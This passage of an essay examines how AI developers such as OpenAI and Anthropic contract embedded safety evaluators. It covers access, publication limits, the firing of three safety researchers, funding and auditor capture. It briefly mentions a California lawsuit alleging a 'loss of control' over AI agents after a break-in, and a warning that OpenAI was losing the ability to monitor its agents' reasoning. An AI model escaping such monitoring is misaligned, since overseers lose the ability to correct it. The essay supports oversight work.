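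OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have a team of six at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. It may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

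OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI has acknowledged that this assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug them during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than auditing.

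OpenAI has also set out procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its earlier principles for assessors, asked for time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But the contract should set a deadline, because otherwise the developer could postpone an embarrassing report for as long as the problem remained.

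| | European Commission | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Commission | Company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can end the audit | Commission | Company | Anthropic, since its pledge is voluntary | Fixed end after four months |
| Access | Documents, model and source code on demand | Left open | Close to that of internal risk staff | Selected models, data and staff |
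| Who may publish | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Left open | METR, with limited removals | Apollo, with removals and limits on staff statements |
| After a failure | Fine, restriction or withdrawal | No legal penalty | Publicity | Publicity |

METR has better access and more freedom to publish than most auditors, but it can't impose penalties. The Commission can, but nobody knows how often it will check developers. A regulator could combine these strengths by choosing embedded evaluators itself and requiring them to report violations to it.

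Developers may still face consequences outside these arrangements. In November, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit can add to the expected penalty, but it is slow and most likely to follow a failure the public already knows about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

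Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him orally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers warned in an open letter that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

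OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

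Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among its assessors in November, although the assessment is narrower than METR wanted.

The dismissals may affect audits even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees act on what they believe. Five people who each had a 10 percent chance of reporting a failed test were enough to deter the invented developer. If fear reduces each person's chance to 4 percent, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 41 to 18 percent, and the developer gains about 26 on average by concealing the failure.

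Apollo's terms do little to reassure a nervous employee. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reproduces an NPR story, explains that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

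OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A better contract would state what employees may tell the auditor and give them a private channel for doing so. If the developer wanted to dismiss someone who had worked with the auditor, an independent person bound to secrecy could review the evidence first. This would protect honest employees and still let the company act on a real leak.

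### Money, staff and secrets

Outside evaluators are small compared with the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. In August, it said it had raised about $71 million in pledges in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations.

One objection is that there are too few auditors to do the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports his point. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement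 they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Random selection lets a team deter violations without reading everything. If a team of six has a 15 percent chance of detecting a particular violation at the invented developer each quarter, a team of ten working at the same pace would have the required 25 percent chance. If hiring four more people takes too long, the auditor should cover fewer areas instead of spreading its six people more thinly.

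The cost, which is another objection, is small compared with what developers spend on computing. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, much as in Gujarat. Because the proposal is voluntary, a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying, a problem that a compulsory levy would avoid.

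Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is well funded but less independent. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's contribution directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. NPR found that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools. An unfavourable report could put that business at risk. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked Enron's fraud, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron.

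Developers also worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator may work for a rival next. Anthropic therefore generally withholds its models' architecture from METR, though it says it will try to share such details when they matter enough. It also keeps METR's embedded team separate from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Agreements like these protect a developer better if they list the categories of secret information in advance and let the auditor appeal a refusal to an independent person. Otherwise, the developer could declare anything secret after the auditor asked for it, and would again control the evidence.

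Auditors can also be captured without money, by coming to like the people they work with and see things their way. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of those companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the industry. A strict ban on such ties would leave almost nobody to do the work. Disclosure, cooling-off periods and regular rotation are more realistic, although the auditor loses some of its knowledge of the company with each rotation. Staggering the rotations would keep some experienced people on the team.

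The regulator can check the records for signs of capture. A captured auditor may drop more of its findings between the draft and final report, or may find fewer problems than a second team finds in the same files. A developer that replaces its auditor soon after a critical report should have to explain why, and the regulator should ask the departing auditor for its account.
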